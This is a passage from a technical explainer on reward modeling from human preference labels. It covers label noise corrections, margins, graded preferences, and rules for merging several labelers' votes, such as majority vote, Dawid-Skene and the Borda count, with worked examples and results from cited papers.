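[(1 − ε) × (loss if A wins) − ε × (loss if B wins)] / (1 − 2ε)

In the example, this restores the gap of 1.39. The pull from a single click is σ(−d) + ε/(1 − 2ε), so the correction adds a constant where smoothing subtracts one. The extra pull offsets the wrong labels on similar pairs, which pull the other way. If a pair is unlike any other, there are no such labels to offset, and the gap grows without limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real error rates between 5 and 20 percent. *ROPO* mentions 40 percent as the upper end. At that rate, the pull at a gap of 0 would be 2.5 instead of 0.5, and the larger pull would also magnify the effect of chance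 variation in the labels. At 50 percent, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

The correction also assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that real errors depend on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested Dr. DPO, a different method with an explicit model of noise, on data in which the researchers had reversed some labels according to the answers' lengths. Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO when they had reversed 20 percent or more of the labels.

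A *margin* m makes the model separate the two scores by more than it otherwise would. If d is the gap between the scores, the loss is −log σ(d − m) and the pull is σ(m − d). Using a margin assumes that the developer knows roughly how large the gap should be. A developer who suspects that a label is wrong can instead flip it, which assumes that it is more likely wrong than right, or discard the comparison.

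The table shows the effect of one click on A, starting from equal scores. Some of the pulls never reach zero, so the table also gives the gap at which the pull has weakened to 0.1.

| Treatment of the click | Pull toward A at a gap of 0 | Gap when the pull is down to 0.1 | Gap where the pull ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary win | 0.50 | 2.20 | Never ends |
| Target of 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
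| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Noise correction, ε = 0.1 | 0.63 | Never that weak | Never ends |
| Margin of 1 | 0.73 | 3.20 | Never ends |
| Flip | −0.50 | −2.20 | Never ends |
| Discard | 0 | No change | No change |

The same click can therefore lead to a gap of 0.4, 3.2 or −2.2. A margin widens the gap, while a soft label narrows it, so margins suit comparisons that annotators feel sure about.

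### Margins in Llama 2

Meta set a margin by hand for each of the labelers' ratings. The larger margins were 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure", and the smaller margins were a third of these. The table gives the helpfulness reward model's accuracy on new comparisons.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
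|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain from margins is about half a percentage point on average and largest where the preference was strongest. Margins also split the scores into a high group and a low group, more sharply with the larger margins. *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the score distribution. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit diminished with scale, and the field has not settled on a standard way of using preference strength.

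### Estimating strength with ten reward models

Many datasets don't record how strong a preference was. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, estimated it by training ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons, each time in a different random order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score in each model and averaged the ten gaps. The average gap was 9.16 for a pair in which the labeler preferred a refusal to reveal a singer's home address over an answer that supplied one, and 0.003 for a pair of almost identical questions about a user's running plans. About a quarter of all pairs had a negative average, meaning that the models on average gave the rejected answer a higher score, even though they had trained on the labeler's choice.

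Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, which the reward models had not trained on. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest average gap, 54.4 percent of those with a gap near 0 and 16.4 percent of the 500 with the lowest.

They also sorted the training pairs by average gap, divided them into ten equal bands and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest bands did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. The remaining bands worked well, though the highest was not the best. On that band the training loss quickly fell to almost 0 while the validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning superficial patterns. Soft labels helped considerably on these pairs, which were the least doubtful, because they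 kept the loss from reaching 0.

Flipping the labels in the two lowest bands made harmful data useful. If 84 percent of the labels in a group are wrong, reversing all of them makes 84 percent right. In the lowest band, soft labels also reduced the damage. A target above 0.5 still trains the model toward the wrong answer, but only up to a limited score gap, so correct labels on similar pairs can more easily outweigh it. After Wang and colleagues flipped this band's labels, soft labels combined with a margin worked better than either alone.

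Wang and colleagues had less success with pairs that were merely ambiguous. In the band between 30 and 40 percent from the bottom, soft labels made almost no difference. If about half the labels there are right, softening weakens the right and wrong ones equally and adds no information about which answer is better. A margin gave a slight improvement, and they suggest that it helps the model separate similar answers. But they set each pair's margin to its average gap, which is close to 0 in this band, so the loss should hardly change and the improvement may be chance. Their printed formula places the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, but this is probably a misprint.

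The next experiments used the whole dataset. The ordinary reward model and one with margins alone predicted the original human validation labels best, with accuracy peaking after about 4,500 training steps. These two models' accuracy fluctuated on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where GPT-4 and the labelers agreed, while models trained with flipped or softened labels remained stable. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first two had overfitted to noise. Another possible explanation is that cleaning the labels made the reward model agree more with GPT-4 and less with the labelers.

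Some evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that cleaning helped. Without any penalty for drifting from the starting point, policies trained on the ordinary and margin-only reward models drifted abruptly late in training, while those trained on the cleaned reward models drifted steadily. For harmful prompts, GPT-4 clearly preferred the new policies' answers, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller.

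### Turning grades into percentages

When labelers report how strong a preference is, the developer doesn't have to estimate its strength but still has to turn each grade into a number. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) replaced the fixed targets of 0, 0.5 and 1 with any value in between, and reports higher rewards than with fixed preferences in simulated robot tasks. However, the program that stood in for the labeler calculated the target from the winning clip's reward alone, so the target measured the winner's quality rather than the strength of the preference. For example, a narrow win between two excellent clips got a target near 1, while a clear win between two poor clips got a target near 0.5.

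Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, state that a graded label is a valid target when, for every pair, the average label equals the share of the population that prefers A. They compare this to a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but the average was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

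If 80 percent of people prefer A, labelers who must choose will produce 80 wins for A and 20 for B in every hundred comparisons. If they can also call a tie, they might produce 60 wins for A and 40 ties. When a win for A counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a win for B as 0, the average label is 0.8 in both cases. The expected loss is also the same, but the variance of a label falls from 0.16 to 0.06 when ties are allowed. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that finer labels of this kind never increase the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data.

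They tested this by treating a large reward model's scores as the true preferences and using them to generate labels with two to five grades. The table gives the accuracy of two small reward models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons from other sources.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
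| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the third option. On new pairs from the training dataset, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The program sampled labels that met the condition exactly, so the experiment shows what happens when graders are unbiased but cannot show whether human graders are unbiased.

A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. With 25 to 75 percent ties, both models became slightly more accurate on the original dataset, but their RewardBench accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. Ties affected overconfidence much more than accuracy. With 25 percent ties, the Llama model's loss against the exact probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33. The models learned nothing when all the training pairs were ties.

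Liu, Pan and colleagues recommend putting percentages in the labeling instructions. "Slightly better" would mean that 75 percent of the population prefers the answer, which corresponds to a gap of 1.10. This removes some of the vagueness, but labelers must then judge how many people prefer an answer rather than how much better it is. For example, nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake, but a labeler who thinks about the size of the difference will call it only slightly better. It isn't clear how well labelers can guess the population share, and their errors may not cancel out. If they underestimate how many people share their taste, the average label will be too close to 0.5.

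A developer can also learn what the grades mean from the data. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that hand-set margins, weights and soft labels rest on no model of how people choose a grade. They place a series of thresholds along the reward gap and learn their positions together with the scores. The probability of the grade between thresholds ζ₁ and ζ₂ is

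σ(ζ₂ − d) − σ(ζ₁ − d)

With one threshold on each side of 0, this is the Rao-Kupper model of ties. Liu, Pan and colleagues had rejected that model partly because they expected a five-grade version to be hard to tune. Learning the thresholds largely removes that difficulty.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each of two datasets with seven grades of preference. On RewardBench, symmetric learned thresholds had the highest average in three of the six cases, weighting the loss by preference strength in two, and soft labels in one. No hand-set method was reliably good. With Llama on the first dataset, thresholds reached 84.3 percent, margins 80.2 and soft labels 72.2, but with Zephyr on the same data, soft labels were ahead by 80.7 to 76.8.

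The learned thresholds also made mistakes look less serious. When the Llama model chose the wrong answer, its average score gap was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Part of this difference may be due to scale, since training penalizes large thresholds and the scores probably shrink with them. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one grade, results hardly changed, because the thresholds moved too. Thresholds can therefore correct for labelers who all use the scale too generously, but they don't identify individual labels with the wrong winner.

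### Asking which preference is stronger

Instead of grading one preference, a labeler can compare two. For example, the labeler prefers a safe answer about the sweater to one that recommends a hot dryer, and prefers a tidy recipe for pasta to a slightly untidy one. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, would ask which of these preferences is stronger. The labeler needs no numerical scale, and the weaker preference's current gap becomes the margin for the stronger:

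−log σ(d_strong − d_weak)

Training treats d_weak as a fixed number because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. In the DPO version, Chittepu and colleagues also limit the margin to between 0 and 10 and calculate it from a slowly updated copy of the policy, because training was otherwise unstable.

In each such question, only the stronger preference changes the policy directly. If the developer pairs preferences at random, a weak one is seldom the stronger of the two, so it mostly serves as a margin. The developer can instead compare every preference with the same number of weaker ones, which gives weak and strong preferences equal attention. Chittepu and colleagues tried both methods on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by language models. They used those scores to compare preferences and trained a 3-billion-parameter policy. The table shows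 how accurately the policy identified the preferred answer and how often another reward model favored the policy's answers over those of ordinary DPO.

| Training | Accuracy | Wins against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Margins equal to the score differences | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Compared preferences, equal attention | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random pairing | 71.1% | 62.4% |

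Equal attention improved overall accuracy by about nine points. Accuracy rose mostly on weak preferences and fell on strong ones, and the policy wrote worse answers than it did with random pairing. A developer who selects a training method by its accuracy on all comparisons may therefore choose the wrong one, because a mistake about a trivial difference counts as much as one about a serious difference.

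When GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences in a smaller experiment, random pairing won 62.2 percent of comparisons against ordinary DPO, and margins from the original scores won 56.9 percent. No people compared preferences in these experiments, so the claim that they find the question easier than a rating scale rests on research about other tasks. The method also assumes that each label names the better response. If the labeler overlooked the dryer in the sweater example, judging the preference strong would add a margin to a wrong label.

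### Whether a model's doubt counts against a label

Flipping a label requires a developer to trust reward models over the person who gave it. This can work, since GPT-4, which had not trained on these labels, also rejected most of those that the ten reward models of Wang and colleagues rejected. But agreement among the ten adds little evidence, because they learned from the same data and probably share the same mistakes. They measure how well a label fits the rest of the dataset, and a label may fit badly because the labeler made a mistake, knew something the others had missed, or had an unusual taste.

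An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) suggests a risk in flipping labels that models disagree with. The researchers randomly swapped the winner and loser in a growing share of Anthropic's comparisons and trained two kinds of reward model on the results. They had to swap 16 percent of the labels to halve the average score gap in the smaller model and 33 percent in the larger. As they swapped more labels, the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped, when the data contained no preference. Ten models trained on very noisy labels could therefore agree that a longer answer is better and flag a careful labeler's choice of the shorter one as an error, and flipping that label would strengthen the bias toward length.

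A gap near 0 is even weaker evidence, because the reward model may be unable to detect what the labeler saw, such as whether hydrogen peroxide harms wool. The pairs that a reward model has trouble ranking include many of the most useful ones for training it, so discarding them all would leave it little new to learn from.

Reward models are better suited to choosing which labels people should check. A developer can give the suspected errors, along with a random sample of other pairs for comparison, to new labelers who don't see the original choices. If the new labelers reverse most of the suspected errors, flipping the rest is reasonable, at least for prompts of the same kind. If they split 60 to 40, the preferences were weak and call for soft labels. If they confirm the original choices, the reward models were wrong.

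## Merging the judgments of several labelers

Suppose five labelers compare answers A and B, and three prefer A while two prefer B. A developer who uses majority voting records a win for A. Other developers train on all five judgments, average them, pick one at random, or discard the pair because the labelers disagreed. Some give more weight to the labelers who seem most reliable.

### From a 3 to 2 split to a score gap

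Majority voting sets the target to 1, so this pair alone would push the gap d between the scores up without limit. If the developer keeps all five judgments as separate training examples, three push d up and two push it down. They balance at d = 0.41, the same gap that a soft label of 0.6 produces. The two methods differ only in how they weight pairs. With separate examples, a pair with five judgments counts five times as much as a pair with one, while with soft labels every pair counts equally.

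The reward model also learns from similar pairs, which limit the effect of any single target. Suppose the dataset contains many pairs like this one, and 60 percent of the population prefers A in each. Most of a five-person panel will prefer A 68 percent of the time, so majority voting teaches the reward model a gap of 0.77 instead of 0.41. Keeping only unanimous pairs makes the learned gap five times too large, because the odds that all five labelers choose A, rather than all five choosing B, are one labeler's odds raised to the fifth power.

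| Rule, with five labelers per pair | Target for a 3 to 2 split | Learned gap if 60% prefer A | Learned gap if 90% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every judgment, or one soft label | 0.6 | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| One labeler at random | 1 or 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.77 | 4.75 |
| Unanimous pairs only | Pair discarded | 2.03 | 10.99 |

None of the rules changes which answer scores higher here, but larger score gaps let the policy drift further from its reference model, as lowering β would. The unanimous rule discards 91 percent of the pairs when 60 percent of people prefer A, and 41 percent when 90 percent do.

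Developers who use vote shares have to decide how to count ties and degrees of preference. For the MultiPref dataset, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side and counts "slightly better" and "clearly better" each as a full vote. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) drops the ties in one of its datasets. With two votes for A, one for B and two ties, the first method gives A a target of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.67. Averaging ratings can produce a value that nobody chose. If three people rate an answer 1 and two rate it 5, the average is 2.6, which rounds to the neutral middle of the scale.

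A share from five people is also a rough estimate, with a typical error of about 22 percentage points when 60 percent of the population prefers A. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) measured how quickly more labelers improve a model that learns from such shares. With five labelers per item, the model reached about 85 percent of its best result at matching the overall distribution of labels, but only 62 percent at predicting how much people disagree about each item. Twenty labelers, more than most developers of reward models pay for, raised the second figure to 89 percent.

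### Weighting votes by reliability

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes labelers as voters who report the label they think fits best, and notes that developers often give reliable labelers more votes. If a labeler is right with probability a, and labelers make their mistakes independently, the best weight for that labeler's vote is

weight = log[a / (1 − a)]

A labeler who is right 95 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 70 percent of the time gets 0.85, so one labeler of the first kind outvotes three of the second. A labeler who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. A labeler who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

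A developer can check how reliable labelers are by mixing in questions with known answers or asking some questions twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes combining several measures of self-consistency, such as whether a labeler gives the same answer later, under a different framing, or with the two responses in the other order. The developer can average these measures or use the lowest, which makes a single failure count heavily. The developer then multiplies the loss on all of that labeler's judgments by the resulting score.

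Without test questions or repeats, a developer can only compare labelers with each other. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where nobody knows the patient's true response. Their algorithm estimates the true labels and each labeler's error rates together. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) sets it out in four steps:

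1. For each item i, set the probability T(i, l) that the true label is l to the share of labelers who chose l.
2. For each labeler, estimate π(l, k), the probability of answering k when the true label is l. This is the sum of T(i, l) over the items that the labeler marked k, divided by the sum over all items that the labeler judged. Also estimate ρ(l), how common each true label is, by averaging T(i, l) over all items.
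3. Recalculate T(i, l) by multiplying ρ(l) by π(l, k) for every labeler who judged the item, where k is that labeler's answer. Then rescale so that the probabilities for each item add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood of the votes hardly changes.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each mark 200 answers as safe or unsafe. They all agree on 94 answers. Ada disagrees with the other two on 22, Ben on 42 and Cleo on 42. Within each of these groups, each labeler marks half the answers safe and half unsafe. The table shows each round of the algorithm.

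| Round | Ada's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Cleo's | Probability that Ben and Cleo are right when Ada disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| End | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

At first the algorithm gives the majority's label even more weight than its share of the votes. But Ada agrees with each of the others more often than they agree with each other, so her estimated accuracy rises, and by the seventh round her vote outweighs theirs. If the final estimates are correct, majority voting would label 89 percent of the answers correctly and the algorithm would label 95 percent correctly.

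Two labelers are not enough for the algorithm to estimate each person's error rate. If Ada and Ben agree on 80 percent of answers, one of them may be perfect and the other right 80 percent of the time, or both may be right 89 percent of the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) therefore uses a two-labeler fit only as a control. The algorithm also needs many judgments from each labeler.

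*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the methods in a simulation with twelve labelers, two of them adversarial. With five labels per item, majority voting recovered 87.3 percent of the true labels, a simple reliability weighting 88.1 percent and Dawid-Skene 94.4 percent. Replacing the adversarial labelers with mediocre ones reduced Dawid-Skene's advantage to 3.0–3.5 percentage points. It grew to about 9–11 points when error rates differed between the two classes, because only Dawid-Skene estimates them separately. However, *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites studies in which majority voting did better with 10 to 20 good labelers, because the more complex models overfitted to noise.

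### When labelers disagree about taste

The algorithm assumes that every item has one true label and that labelers answer independently given that label, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. If Ben and Cleo tend to overlook the same kind of danger, the algorithm may treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

Assuming that each pair has one true label causes a larger problem. Suppose each pair contains a short answer and a long one, three labelers always prefer the short answer, and two always prefer the long one. The vote share for the short answer is 0.6. In the first round, the algorithm estimates that the three are right 60 percent of the time and the two 40 percent of the time. It gives a negative weight to any labeler it estimates is right less than half the time, so the two votes for the long answer count in favor of the short one. The estimated probability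 that the short answer is the true label rises to 0.88 in the first round and above 0.9999 in the second.

Majority voting discards the minority's votes here, while Dawid-Skene uses them as further evidence for the majority. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* reports a similar effect in safety ratings of chatbot conversations, where the algorithm treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence and put most of the probability on "unsafe". The paper notes that the algorithm was working as intended, since it is designed to recover a single class.

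A later model called GLAD also estimates how hard each item is. In GLAD, a labeler with skill α is right about an item with easiness β with probability σ(αβ). A labeler with a skill of 2 is right 88 percent of the time when β is 1 and 55 percent when β is 0.1. GLAD can therefore attribute disagreement to the item instead of the labelers, but it still assumes that a right answer exists.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this kind of estimation to preferences. The method infers each labeler's reliability and a "true preference" for each comparison, and gives more weight in training to the comparisons it rates as reliable. The paper observes that labelers disagree most about controversial and subjective topics, but a single true preference is least likely to exist on those topics.

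### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Keeping every judgment avoids the search for a true label, but the reward model still has to give each answer a single score. In the usual setup, which *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) formalizes, a randomly chosen labeler makes each comparison, and all the comparisons go into one dataset. The reward model's input doesn't include who made each comparison. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeler's identity or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful or the less harmful answer.

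They prove that, with hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule. In their version, an answer's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other answers. The proof uses the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to each answer's score, which is proportional to the answer's predicted wins minus its actual wins. At the minimum this derivative is 0, so each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must have won more comparisons on average.

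Suppose A is a short answer, B is a full page, and C is the same page with a pointless introduction. Sixty percent of labelers want a short answer and rank the three A, B, C from best to worst. The other 40 percent want detail and rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins and the scores that best fit these results, with B's score set to 0.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Score |
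|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.31 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | −1.55 |

A majority prefers A to B, but B gets the highest score. The reward model predicts that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do. A would win without the padded answer C, even though no labeler ranks C first. Adding a second padded answer would raise B's average win rate to 0.8 and leave A's at 0.6. The ranking of two good answers can therefore depend on which bad answers the developer happened to sample.

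A developer who took a majority vote on each pair before training would get a different ranking. A would beat both B and C, B would beat C, and the reward model would score A highest. So the choice between majority voting and keeping every judgment can change which answer wins, which it never did with a single pair. With three or more answers, majority votes can also form a cycle. If a third of labelers rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

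In the first example, B may deserve to win instead of A, because B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40 percent of labelers rank A last. Whether B is the better compromise depends on how strongly each group feels about the choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants that learns to say little about a grant for low-income students, because most of its users have high incomes and would rather read something else. Including the information would bother the majority only a little and help the minority a lot, but each comparison counts the same.

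Comparisons cannot show how strongly people prefer one answer to another, however many a developer collects. Suppose half of all users would gain 3 points of benefit from an answer and the other half would lose 1. The answer is good on average, but it wins only half of its comparisons with an answer worth 0 to everyone. If half would gain 1 and the other half would lose 3, the answer would still win half of its comparisons, but it would be bad on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Ranking answers by the share of comparisons they win gives the same order as ranking them by average benefit if people's disagreement follows the same distribution for every answer, except when that distribution is unusual.

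The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons between randomly chosen answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Most real datasets have only two answers per prompt, in which case the Borda count always agrees with the majority. The theorem matters more for features that many answers share, such as length or caution. A reward model cannot score each answer separately, so it learns a general weight for these features from a mixture of comparisons like those in the table.

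A developer can avoid being limited to the Borda count by training a model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people prefer the first. The developer can then use those shares to calculate the Borda count or apply other rules, such as the Copeland rule, which counts how many other answers each one beats by majority. The pooled shares are not enough for some rules, such as counting first choices, which requires knowing each labeler's favorite answer.

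### The incentive to misreport

Under a Borda count, labelers can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. In the example, labelers who want the short answer, A, could falsely claim that the padded page, C, is better than the page, B, while still reporting their true opinion of A. B would then lose comparisons that it used to win. If slightly more than a third of them did so, B's average win rate would fall below 0.6 and A would get the highest score.

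If the whole group lied, the average win rates would be 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C. The reward model would then score the padded page above the unpadded version, although every labeler believes the unpadded version is better. A policy trained on these scores could learn to pad every long answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues present this as a vulnerability but do not measure how often labelers lie. Paid crowdworkers probably have little reason to lie, since they don't know how others vote and may not care how the system behaves. The risk is greater when the comparisons come from volunteers or users with a stake in the outcome, as on political questions.

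### How merging rules changed a model's toxicity

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on the same human ratings, merged by five different rules. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and showed each five answers to prompts about gender. Participants rated every answer on a 5-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filters, which was sometimes told to reply as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy.

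An average of 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 answers. They disagreed in 85.3 percent of cases, ranging from 84.5 percent for sensitivity to 86.2 percent for helpfulness. Any difference counted as disagreement, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing at random from five options would disagree 96 percent of the time.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. On a sample of 50 answers, its judgments of toxicity and emotional awareness agreed with those of two human experts 85 percent of the time. The table shows the average change relative to the untrained models. The middle column is calculated from the number of answers and ratings, and its last entry assumes that people disagreed about toxicity as often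 as they did overall.

| Merging rule | Toxicity labels left after merging | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest grade | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous answers only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did, and six times as much as requiring agreement did. They conclude that disagreement is a useful signal that majority voting suppresses. The merging rule also mattered more than whose ratings they used. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18 percent lower than women's, but models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores only 0.035 lower than models trained on men's.

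The amount of data may explain part of the effect. Ali and colleagues used equal numbers of ratings from women and men when comparing those groups, but they do not report equalizing the amount of data when comparing merging rules. They note that requiring agreement leaves fewer examples. Keeping every rating provides about 20 times as many labels as requiring unanimity, so the weak result for unanimous answers is not good evidence that agreement itself is harmful.

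Averaging, majority voting and picking one person's rating all produce the same number of merged labels, which makes them easier to compare. Averaging did clearly better than the other two, and nearly as well as keeping every rating, with a third as many labels. The test of majority voting was unusual, though, because with about three raters and five grades there is often no most common rating, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. If three people choose 1, 2 and 5, majority voting is the same as picking one of them at random. Such ties probably explain why the two rules had similar results. A tie cannot occur when an odd number of labelers choose between two options.

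Rules with the same number of labels may also have produced different numbers of DPO pairs. DPO needs a winner and a loser, but participants rated answers one at a time. Ali and colleagues write in the appendix that they made the better-rated answer the winner and the worse-rated one the loser, but they don't explain there how they matched the answers or treated equal ratings. If they dropped equal ratings, a rule that gives many answers the same rating would leave fewer pairs.

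The same problem affects their experiment with rating scales. Participants used only a 5-point scale, and Ali and colleagues converted the ratings to a 3-point and a binary scale. For the 3-point scale, they merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree". For the binary scale, they also dropped every neutral rating. The 5-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, the 3-point scale by 0.225 and the binary scale by 0.198. The difference between the last two therefore shows the effect of discarding neutral labels, which made the reduction about 12 percent smaller. An answer rated neutral can lose to a harmless one and win against a toxic one, so dropping it removes pairs of both kinds. The experiment does not test how people would have rated answers on a shorter scale, where those with a mild opinion would have had to choose a side.

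In another experiment, Ali and colleagues turned ratings directly into rewards for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. A neutral rating earned 0.5, halfway between the worst and best ratings. When the models trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, GRPO reduced toxicity by 0.020 and DPO by 0.159. Because the whole method changed, this difference doesn't show whether 0.5 was the right reward for a neutral rating.

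Lower toxicity also doesn't mean that a model reflects its labelers' judgments more accurately. A rule that gave extra votes to the most easily offended participants might have reduced toxicity further while misrepresenting everyone else. To measure accuracy, Ali and colleagues would have had to set aside some people's ratings and test whether each model predicted them. Their results are useful to developers who want to reduce toxicity, because they show which rule reduced it most under these conditions.

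### Whether to drop disputed items

The case for training only on items that labelers agree about depends on disagreement coming mostly from mistakes. If each labeler is right 80 percent of the time, three labelers all give the right answer 51.2 percent of the time and all give the wrong one 0.8 percent of the time, so 98.5 percent of the unanimous labels are correct. The developer loses about half the items but can collect more. Items on which labelers are evenly split seem to offer little anyway, because they don't show which answer is better.

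If 80 percent of people have one taste and 20 percent have another, and nobody makes a mistake, filtering out disputed comparisons reduces the minority's share of the labels from 20 percent to 1.5 percent. The reward model then learns a large gap where the population has a moderate preference. Like a tie, an even split keeps the reward model from rewarding a difference that people do not agree about. From the votes alone, a developer cannot tell whether labelers disagree because of mistakes or because their tastes differ.

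Filtering also changes which kinds of items remain. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* scores each item's ambiguity by combining labelers' estimated reliability with a classifier's confidence during training, then removes the most ambiguous items. On one simulated dataset, removing 10 percent of the items improved the classifier, but removing many more made it worse. On another, the ambiguous items were worth keeping because they were hard for every labeler. According to the paper, filtering may remove more of one ambiguous class than of others, and a class may disappear entirely if all its items fall below the cutoff. In a chatbot dataset, medical or legal questions might become scarce because they are hard to judge.

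A developer can reduce errors without removing minority tastes by discarding or down-weighting only the answers that change when a labeler is asked the same question again. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* separates this inconsistency from the variation between people who answer consistently but differently. Filtering out inconsistent answers does not catch a labeler who makes the same factual mistake every time, so questions with a checkable answer still need an expert or a test.

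Whichever rule a developer uses, it is worth storing each vote with an anonymous code for the labeler, because the developer can then calculate every merged target in this section. A developer who keeps only the winners cannot recover the votes.

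## Why labelers disagree and whether reward models can tell

Disputed answers offer some clues about whether labelers made mistakes or differ in taste, which votes alone can't show. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) read a sample of disputed pairs from the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets and tested whether reward models can predict which pairs people will dispute.

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people who chose the better answer or called a tie, and said whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five labelers who rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from these ratings, counting a difference of 1 as slight and a larger one as significant. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out items with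 high disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues kept them and published the individual judgments for both datasets.

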